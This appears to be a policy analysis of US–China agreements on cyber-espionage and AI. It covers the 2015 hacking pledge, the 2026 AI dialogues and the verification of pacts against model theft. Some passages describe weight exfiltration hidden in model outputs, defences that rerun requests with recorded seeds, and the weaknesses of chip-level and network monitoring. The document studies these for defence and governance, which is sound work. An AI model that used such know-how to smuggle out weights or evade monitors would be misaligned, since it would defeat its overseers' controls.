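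The agreement is often described as covering only hacking, which is true of its main promise. A government could still bribe an engineer without breaking that promise. But in a separate White House *FACT SHEET* (2015) on economic relations, both countries also affirmed that states "should not" steal trade secrets for their companies, with no mention of the method. This wording is weaker than "will not", and the statement got much less attention. The next sentence of the fact sheet says that neither states nor companies should use illegal methods to gain commercial benefits from technology.

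### Did Chinese hacking fall?

FireEye studied 72 hacker groups that it believed were working from China or for the Chinese state. It counted 262 break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) puts the number of active break-ins at more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. A break-in that lasted half a year presumably appears in six of the monthly counts.

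FireEye could see only its own customers and the cases it investigated. Its latest figures are also the least reliable, because companies often take months to discover an intruder (the median in 2015 was 146 days, according to Mandiant). So many of the break-ins under way in spring 2016 would not have been discovered by June, when FireEye published. But even if the true number were three or four times FireEye's count, it would still be far below the 2014 level. FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the fall.

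In Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), American security executives and government advisers also said that China appeared to be keeping its promise. The top American counterintelligence official had said in November 2015 that nothing had changed, but that was less than two months after the summit.

It is harder to say why the hacking fell. The table compares the main explanations with the timing.

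| Explanation | When it happened | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The Obama–Xi promise | September 2015 | Too late to have started the fall in mid-2014 |
| Public exposure and criminal charges | From February 2013, with charges in May 2014 | Fits the start of the fall well |
| Reform of the Chinese army | Anti-corruption drive from 2013; new cyber command in December 2015 | Explains the low figures of 2016 better than the start of the fall |
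| Stealthier methods | Unclear | Would reduce the number of break-ins discovered, but not necessarily the number that happened |
| A switch to other countries | From late 2015 | Explains fewer attacks on American firms, but not fewer attacks overall |

FireEye concluded that the promise was only one of several changes, most of which were already under way. Hacking had been falling for a year when it dropped further just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

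The army's reforms probably mattered. Xi wanted to bring scattered hacking units under central control and stop officers using state resources for their own purposes. Officers who had been selling stolen designs on the side would have had good reason to stop even without the agreement between the two presidents. *From Blurred Lines to Red Lines* (Faesen, Sweijs and colleagues, 2020) adds that China moved some of the army's spying to its civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. That move would have disrupted operations for a while and then left them to more skilful spies.

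Some evidence suggests that hackers also changed targets. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters (Gadgets 360, 2016) that Chinese-speaking groups had stepped up their attacks on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. One group seemed to have switched from American energy companies to Russian government targets. China had not promised to stop spying on governments.

It was hard to tell whether the hacking that continued broke China's promise. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, but FireEye did not see them take anything. Early that year, another group returned to an American software company and looked at navigation project files that it had apparently prepared to copy in 2014. Navigation software can serve military or commercial purposes, and FireEye acknowledged that nobody can classify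 a theft like this without knowing what the thief does with the data, so even clear proof of theft might not have shown a violation.

Attacks on American companies probably did fall, and American pressure probably helped cause this, since the fall began within weeks or months of the first criminal charges. The promise itself may have kept attacks low for another year or so, but the evidence is not enough to separate its effect from that of the army's reforms.

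### How the promise broke down

Faesen and colleagues date the return of Chinese commercial hacking to 2017. The Trump administration's best-known document making the case against China, a March 2018 report by the US Trade Representative, is weak evidence of that return. The report, quoted by Asia Times, says that the Chinese government had supported hacking of American companies for over a decade, and much of that period was before the promise. Trump's memorandum ordering tariffs, published in the Federal Register (2018), repeats the accusation without saying when the thefts took place.

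A November 2018 update was more relevant. FreightWaves' *USTR* quotes the update's finding that the thefts had become more frequent and sophisticated since March. One supporting example was a security company's finding that attacks on manufacturers had risen sharply, which does not show that the Chinese state was responsible. The administration was also using these findings to justify tariffs, so it had an incentive to make the thefts sound serious.

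In November 2017, prosecutors announced criminal charges against three people at Boyusec, a Chinese security company, for hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble. They dated the theft from Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment, to the winter of 2015–16, months after the summit and during the supposed lull. But they did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement, so the case does not prove that the government broke its word.

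In December 2018, American prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, alleged members of a group known as APT10, with stealing from more than 45 technology companies in a campaign that lasted until that year. The prosecutors said the two men worked with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials said that China had violated the 2015 agreement, and Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Germany and Poland also condemned the theft. Neither man has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

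China's foreign ministry denied all of this, saying that the United States had made up the charges and that the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets. Xi had told reporters in 2015 that China "strongly opposes and combats" such theft. Neither government has formally withdrawn from the agreement, and in October 2017 both confirmed that they would continue to implement it.

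Faesen and colleagues think China stopped complying mainly because relations got worse after Trump took office. China had accepted the agreement to improve relations and avoid sanctions. Once it faced tariffs and investment restrictions whatever its hackers did, it had little reason to hold them back. This is plausible, but the timing is a problem if the theft resumed in 2017, because the main tariffs didn't begin until 2018.

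Another of their explanations fits the dates better. Some experts believe that Chinese officials never accepted the American distinction between spying for security and spying for profit. In this view, the officials concluded that Washington mainly objected to crude, noisy hacking and would accept a smaller number of skilful operations like those of the NSA. If so, the two governments understood the agreement differently.

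### Other agreements

China made similar promises to Britain in 2015, Germany in 2016, and Australia and Canada in 2017. These promises do not seem to have worked any better. The German talks produced no concrete results, because the Germans wanted to discuss commercial theft and the Chinese preferred to discuss cyberterrorism. Australia publicly accused China of commercial theft in December 2018, twenty months after China made its promise.

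Three broader agreements also bear on the subject.

| Agreement | What it asks of states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| G20 leaders' statement, 2015 | Not to steal trade secrets by hacking for the benefit of companies | Spying for security; any checks or penalties |
| UN norms for cyberspace, 2015 | Not to damage critical infrastructure in peacetime, among other things | Commercial espionage |
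| TRIPS, article 39, in force since 1995 | To let owners of trade secrets act against dishonest competitors | Spying in other countries |

The G20 statement came two months after the Obama–Xi promise and extended the same rule to Russia, Brazil, India and France, among others. China had now made the promise to the whole group, so the United States could cite the statement when it accused China. But it is a political statement, and no institution checks whether members comply.

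The United States had first tried to get the rule against commercial espionage into the UN's July 2015 report but, according to Faesen and colleagues, failed. One of the report's eleven voluntary norms asks states not to knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. That norm would cover commercial hacking only if international law forbade such hacking, which is doubtful. Governments reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021 and agreed in July 2025 to continue the talks in a permanent forum, but they have never added a rule against commercial espionage.

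TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, is binding, unlike the other two. Its article on trade secrets covers information that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and subject to reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Each member must give the owners of such information a legal way to stop others from acquiring or using it dishonestly. Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence whom Rascoff cites, argues that TRIPS supports the American distinction because it treats a commercial purpose as part of what makes such conduct wrong.

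The WTO's rules mostly concern what a government does within its own territory, as the Russian International Affairs Council's post points out. TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement, requires China to let an American company sue a Chinese competitor that uses its stolen secrets in China, but it does not clearly forbid a Chinese agency from stealing those secrets from a computer in California. No government has brought a WTO case over state espionage. A government that did might not get a final ruling, because the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

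### Would a similar promise work for AI?

In 2015 the threat of US sanctions was new, China's large companies had a lot to lose from them, and Xi wanted a successful visit. Since then the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and blacklisted many of its technology firms, so it has fewer fresh threats to make. But it also has more to offer, since it could relax some of these restrictions. Such an offer would work only if Beijing believed that the restrictions depended on its spies' behavior rather than on the general state of relations.

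The distinction between security and profit was already hard to apply to navigation software, and it is close to useless for AI, because the same model can write software for paying customers and look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. A government that stole its weights could always claim a national security purpose. The American directive of 2014 would let American agencies make the same argument. A workable agreement would probably have to forbid the theft of particular things, such as model weights, whatever the purpose. The United States would then have to give up the option of stealing a Chinese model for military reasons, which its own rule currently allows.

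An AI agreement would also have to work better than the 2015 promise did, even at its best. A 90% fall in hacking matters less when a single success is enough and the hackers who remain are the best ones. As an invented example, suppose that hackers make 70 attempts a year to steal a leading model's weights from AI developers, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. With only five attempts, it falls to 23%, but if those five are more skilful and each has a 15% chance, it is 56%.

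Distillation falls largely outside the 2015 promise. A model's answers are not confidential, because its developer sells them. The promise also binds governments, while the American agencies accuse companies. The agencies allege that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns, but that would not amount to supporting them. The forgotten sentence about companies and illegal methods comes closer, since American officials could argue that it covers a firm that uses thousands of false accounts, though Beijing would probably disagree.

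Rascoff suggests that China might come to accept the American rule as its technology industry grows, since a country with more secrets of its own has more to gain from a ban on stealing them. Beijing's reported travel restrictions suggest that Chinese AI developers now have such secrets. Since these developers mostly publish their weights, China would gain more from a ban on stealing algorithmic insights than from a ban on stealing weights, although stolen insights are much harder to trace.

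## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. According to the American side, their presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The published passages on AI do not mention theft, distillation or the protection of models. The 2015 promise on hacking, despite its gaps, is therefore still the closest the two countries have come to an agreement about stealing AI.

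### From Beijing to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, according to a history from Fudan University in Shanghai. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The best known is a November 2024 statement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

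A few days after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to a new dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not formally announced the dialogue at that point, though Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

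Some supporters of the talks valued them as a way to learn about the other side rather than as a step towards trust. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Jeannette Chu, once the senior American export-control official in Beijing, argued in July that the talks would show Washington where China is going with AI and where it is vulnerable. A Chinese official could make the same case for talking to Americans, and if both sides attend partly to learn about the other, each has reason to reveal little.

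Before the September summit, Washington's priority was to curb cyberattacks by AI, while Beijing hoped to reopen the question of American chip controls, according to press reports collected in *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026). Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, and chip controls stayed off the agenda, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported.

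Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced the agreement. Each government published its own version, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
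| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the new channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The difference in names matters little, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The presidents disagreed more in their public statements. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and called for AI that is "always under human control" (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

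A reporter then asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China now agreed with the American approach, which favours narrow warnings between particular countries over broad global rules. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly, but said that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was willing to keep talking to the United States (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)).

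### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first promise is much broader, since most military decisions are not major. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's more general position that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

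Even in Bessent's broader wording, the understanding would hardly affect espionage. A spy agency's use of AI agents to copy a rival's model weights is not a major military operation, and a human may well have approved it.

It is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place in November. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later neither government had announced a separate date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet, still described the session as planned for that month. By 5 December neither government appeared to have reported holding it. The officials may have counted the presidents' meeting as the promised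 exchange, met without announcing it, or missed the date.

Theft was in the news that week. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of the chip designer Nvidia over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said the presidents, who were trying to preserve a trade truce, did not discuss the allegations.

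Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department added to the pressure on China by further restricting its access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Washington could one day relax these and earlier restrictions in return for a Chinese promise not to steal.

### What is undecided about the incident channel

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or what the other side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Christopher LaRoche, cited in the same article, compares the channel to the crisis line between Washington and Moscow and warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

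The most detailed Chinese account is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media channel linked to the state broadcaster, which spoke to people on the Chinese side of the negotiations. According to the article, the two countries first need to agree on what counts as a major risk and on which behaviour means that a model is seriously out of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Consequences for failing to report go well beyond anything Bessent has described in public, and would be the hardest part to enforce.

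A government will use the channel when a warning helps it more than silence does. Suppose a government loses 1 point in embarrassment and secrecy by admitting to an incident, and 50 points if its rival mistakes the incident for an attack. If a warning would prevent the mistake, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2%. That chance is well above 2% when an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese bank during a test. A government has no such reason to report a theft of weights that only the victim has noticed, because the rival can't misread an incident it doesn't know about.

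The channel would be no use for reporting thefts by the rival, because the victim would reveal to the rival that it had detected the theft. It could help if a criminal or terrorist group stole a dangerous model, because the group might attack either country. Nothing published yet shows whether such a theft would count as an AI incident.

The two governments may have started with a warning channel because both lose if an accident leads to a war. That makes the channel close to an assurance game, unlike theft. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested a different order to the UN Security Council. He would begin with small bans that every country could accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check compliance, and only then set up a global alert system.

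### A promise not to steal or sabotage models

Neither government has publicly proposed a pact against stealing AI models. The closest official text is China's Global Initiative on Data Security, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi launched in September 2020. It calls on states to oppose hacking that damages other countries' critical infrastructure or steals important data from it. It makes no exception for national security, so on paper it is stricter than the American rule, which forbids only stealing to benefit companies. But it does not specify whether an AI developer counts as critical infrastructure. China also launched it while the United States was trying to drive Chinese technology firms out of other countries' networks, so Washington had little reason to take it as a serious offer.

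Chinese and American scholars convened by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies have studied a similar problem in nuclear weapons. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (2021) examines hacking of the systems that control nuclear forces. An intruder who only wants to read these systems looks much like one who is preparing to disable them, so spying can start an unwanted crisis. The same risk exists at a data centre that holds an unreleased model, because an intruder trying to steal the model looks much like one preparing sabotage. This is a reason to cover theft and sabotage in one agreement.

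Combining them might also persuade a country that is behind. In the earlier example, that country refuses a ban on theft because it gets 5 points when both steal and only 3 when neither does. Suppose the two countries also sabotage each other's data centres, and each loses 3 points as a result.

| | Leader gets | Laggard gets |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 2 |
| Ban on sabotage only | 3 | 5 |
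| Ban on theft and sabotage | 6 | 3 |

The laggard now prefers a ban on both to no agreement. But it would prefer a ban on sabotage alone, so the leader would have to insist on the full package and would gain nothing while it held out. The package also works only if sabotage would lower the laggard's payoff by more than 2 points. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's AI developer, so China would probably see little to gain from the package now.

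### Common minimum security for dangerous models

A different kind of pact would require each country to protect its own most dangerous models. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues for this by comparison with nuclear materials, which the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep from terrorists even while they threatened each other. In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an alert helps only after something has gone wrong. Such rules could easily include security requirements.

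The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese national standards committee published in September 2024, already lists the theft of a model's parameters among the risks of AI. Yuyuan Tantian's proposal for a shared scale of risk would help the United States and China set minimum security standards for dangerous models, because they must first agree on which models are dangerous.

Both governments could accept RAND's SL3 as a minimum security level without giving up their own spying, and both would be safer from third parties. At SL4, defences would also start to keep out each other's spies, so China would have the same reason to refuse that minimum as it has to refuse a ban on theft.

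A bigger obstacle is that Chinese developers publish most of their leading models, and China has made sharing AI part of its diplomacy. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, and Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A minimum would therefore have to apply only to a few very dangerous models. China might accept that if it feared what terrorists or separatists could do with its models, but it would give up more than the United States, whose leading developers already keep their weights secret.

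### Helping a rival to protect its models

A government could go further and give its rival the means to protect dangerous technology, as the United States has done with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies these cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Much of the paper concerns permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone without the right code from setting off a weapon.

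| Recipient | What the United States did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Described the locks openly, including in a 1962 speech by a Pentagon official | Moscow could build its own without American help |
| Russia, 1990s | Sent laboratory scientists to help guard and count nuclear material | Years of close cooperation |
| China, 1990s | Began contacts between weapons laboratories, but did not share the locks | Contacts ended amid accusations of Chinese spying |
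| Pakistan, after 2001 | Paid for training, fences and detection equipment, but did not share the locks | Pakistan accepted limited help and feared hidden switches in American devices |

Ding argues that the technology matters as well as the politics. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, even to an enemy. To share a complicated system, experts from both sides have to work together for a long time. They will do this only if they trust each other, and the work may reveal secrets about the weapons.

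The Chinese case is the most relevant to AI and the least encouraging. Both countries had an interest in safer Chinese warheads, but suspicion of espionage ended the contacts that might have made the warheads safer. American AI laboratories that invited Chinese engineers to study their defences would also risk espionage, because anyone who learns how a defence works also learns something about how to get past it.

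AI also differs from the nuclear cases. Better Soviet locks did the United States no harm, because American spies had no plan to steal Soviet warheads. Better defences at a Chinese AI developer, however, would keep out American spies along with everyone else. Sharing defences would matter mainly for unreleased Chinese models, which are the ones American intelligence most wants to see.

China might not trust what it received. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia's more powerful H200 can keep a model's weights encrypted while the model runs, which is one of the measures RAND lists for SL4. The United States lets Chinese companies buy the H200 under licence, but Bessent says they have ordered few because China wants to build its own chips.

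Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. Publishing is the simplest way to do this, as in 1962. The first draft of the SL5 standard is already public, so Chinese developers can copy its designs, check them for traps and build the equipment themselves.

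## Could a pact against theft, or for stronger defence, be verified?

Publishing a security standard helps a rival protect its models, but does not show whether the rival has protected them. Governments could make each other three promises about AI security: not to steal, to protect their own models to an agreed level, and to limit what they train or run. Today no government could check any of these promises well enough to be sure that a determined rival was keeping it. Limits on large-scale training would be the easiest to check, and a promise not to steal would be the hardest.

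| Promise | What an inspector would need to see | What a rival can check today |
|---|---|---|
| Not to steal | The files of spy agencies, and of anyone they might hire | Only thefts that victims detect, and some copying that shows in a public model's behaviour |
| To protect models to an agreed level | Networks, buildings, staff rules and every copy of the weights | Little, beyond what employees are willing to reveal |
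| To limit training or use | Where the chips are and what they compute | Where most very large data centres are, but not what they compute |

### Why theft is hardest to check

A pact against stealing AI models would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count because each missile is in one place. Copying a model leaves the original where it was, so inspectors who visited the victim would find nothing missing. The copy fits on a few disks, which a thief can keep in any building. To confirm that a state had stolen nothing, inspectors would have to read its spy agencies' files, and no government would agree to that because it would also expose all the spying that the pact allowed.

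Even the files might not show whether a government had kept to the pact, because it can have contractors or criminals steal for it. A pact would therefore depend on victims catching thieves and proving who sent them, which they probably do too rarely to make restraint worthwhile.

### Signs that a model is a copy

If a thief puts a model with copied weights on sale, the owner can test it with a passphrase planted in the original, or compare the weights directly if the thief has published them. Distillation is harder to prove, because the copier's model has different weights and often a different design.

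Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, tested one method of detecting distillation, using small models. They trained some models on the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and others only on correct answers, then measured how well each group predicted Qwen's reasoning. A suspect model that predicts it as well as the known copies do is probably a copy too. The test identified every distilled model at a 2% risk of flagging one that wasn't distilled, but it covered only one original model and one suspect model design.

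Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* that it is very hard to tell from a finished model alone which model it learned from. It is manageable if an earlier version of the same model is available for comparison. If, for example, the new version's answers have moved more towards Claude's than towards any other model's, it probably trained on Claude's answers. Chinese developers publish one version after another, so outsiders should often be able to make this comparison. However, the earlier version may also have learned from several American models, which makes the result less clear.

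Developers can make copying easier to prove by watermarking their models' answers, which means favouring certain words in a secret pattern that a copier's model picks up. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, favour the words that a copier's model is most likely to absorb, with little loss of quality. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test for such patterns that caught 96% to 100% of the copies of each of four models when set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent models. When set to wrongly flag 0.1%, it caught 45% of copies across 24 model designs, while an older method caught 1.3%.

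The stricter threshold matters when a positive result would lead to an accusation against a foreign company. Suppose investigators test 20 models, five of which are copies. At the 5% threshold they would catch nearly all five, but would have a 54% chance of accusing at least one innocent developer. At 0.1% that chance falls to 1.5%, but they would catch only two or three of the copies.

None of these tests works on a model that a spy agency uses only in its own buildings. Evidence that a company distilled a model also doesn't show whether its government ordered it to.

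### Inspections can help a thief

Even where inspectors could verify compliance, a state may refuse to let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem has prevented many arms-control agreements. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain by attacking. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no agreement is possible.

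In their model, a state that could secretly build a weapon keeps its word when:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ (lambda) is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, G is what success would gain, k is the cost of trying, and S is what the state would lose if the agreement collapsed. The chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded is τ (tau), and δ is again the weight on the next period. If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, G is 100, k is 2 and S is 30, the other side must detect cheating at least 49% of the time.

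The formula assumes that everyone learns of the new weapon once it works. A successful theft can stay secret, so a thief loses S only if someone detects the theft. With the same numbers, the required chance of detection rises to 59%.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security and the concealment of weapons. Saddam had reason to fear the inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

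Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, which only inspectors could have checked. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The three settings that Coe and Vaynman studied, including the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. The settings were therefore important, but their share of spending doesn't show how often this problem prevented an agreement, because states that distrust each other have other reasons to refuse limits. Officials on several sides did record this worry in private papers, though, where they had less reason to invent an excuse.

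The problem looks severe for AI laboratories. A full inspection of a laboratory's defences would produce a list of its weak points, which is what a thief most wants. An inspection of its training methods would reveal algorithmic insights, and an inspector could memorise the shortest of them. At SL5, where a company must supervise everyone who goes near the weights, merely admitting a rival's inspectors would weaken the company's defences.

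Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers' information security. Some domestic laws already provide for auditors of this kind. Between rivals, though, each side would have to believe that the auditors were impartial and that the other's spies had not recruited any of them, and Iraq's experience gives reason to doubt the second.

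### An inspection that kept secrets

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how a narrower inspection can work. It banned a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. The missiles were too small and mobile for satellites to count reliably.

The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, the Americans asked for access to a single production site. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged they would learn enough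 at an acceptable risk.

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

The sensor worked because the two sides had agreed on a yes-or-no question and could answer it by detecting a physical feature of the banned missile. Large-scale AI training also has a detectable feature, because it draws power in a recognisable rhythm. A stolen model is a file like any other, so it has no such feature. With good security, some defences are easy to see and others are not.

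### Checking a rival's defences

Strong security requires that no copy of the weights sits on a badly guarded machine, which is very hard to check by sampling. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 machines and one of them holds a forgotten copy. Inspectors who search 100 machines at random have only a 10% chance of finding it. To have a 90% chance, they would have to search 900, which would teach them a great deal about the laboratory's network.

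Rules about how people work are easier to check. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) leave companies' general cybersecurity outside their main analysis. But they note that whistleblowers could reveal whether most employees follow security practices that plainly affect their working day, such as a ban on personal devices. Employees would be much less likely to know whether the encryption was sound.

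Inspectors might also be able to check a limit on outgoing data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. It would record a timestamp and a hash of everything that passes, and inspectors could later compare this record with the work the operator declared. Such a device could presumably also count the outgoing data, so inspectors could check compliance with the daily limit in the SL5 draft without seeing inside the data centre.

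That limit works only for models that few people use. A company with millions of customers must send out huge numbers of answers, and a hacker who controls its servers could hide pieces of the weights in them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a defence in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A model chooses its words partly at random, but these choices come from a starting number, or seed, which the company can record. A separate, trusted computer can then rerun a request with the same seed and should get almost the same answer. If the original answer differs too much from the rerun, it may contain hidden data.

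The researchers tested this on four freely available models with up to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, the check cut the information a thief could smuggle out unnoticed to under 0.5% of what would be possible without it. A thief who could have extracted a one-terabyte model in about a day would then need more than 200 days. Stealing a released model saves a rival perhaps four months to a year, so the delay would cancel much of the time gained.

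The rate of false alarms is less certain. Rinberg and colleagues give it as under 1% in their summary and 0.01% in their introduction, which would mean up to 10,000 false alarms per million checks or only 100. The method also doesn't protect against a thief who takes the weights by another route, such as a backup or a bribed engineer. Its main attraction for a pact is that the trusted computer can be separate from the company's servers, so two governments could in principle vet that one system together without inspecting the rest of the network.

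### Counting chips

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with chips, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into three parts: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure known ones are used within the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips with today's methods, because so few companies are involved. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and three companies make nearly all the specialised memory. But the paper leaves aside politics, and China would have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories.

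Finding chips that already exist is harder. Epoch AI used public records and satellite images to locate the data centres that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a spy agency could surely find more. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

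Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as AI needs less computing, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail.

Governments could also check where a known chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 such mechanisms and describes software location checks as achievable soon. The tools a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, are still in research.

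### Checking what the chips do

An influential early design for checking training came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. It has three steps:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how the run produced those snapshots.
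3. Governments monitor the supply of chips so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.

Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of chips. If 1% of a country's chips had been used in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The developer would then have to account for that chip's snapshot, and inspectors could rerun a short piece of the declared training to see whether it gave the same result. Shavit's design keeps models, data and methods confidential, but it depends on the chip's own software, which the chip's owner has ample opportunity to attack.

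Baker and colleagues respond to such weaknesses with six layers of checks, each of which could catch a violation that the others missed.

| Layer | How it would catch a violation | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Hackers have repeatedly broken such features | Partly built, probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | In development |
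| Physical sensors | Power use reveals work that the operator has not declared | Imprecise, so small violations can hide | In development |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Results are hard to show to others | In use already |

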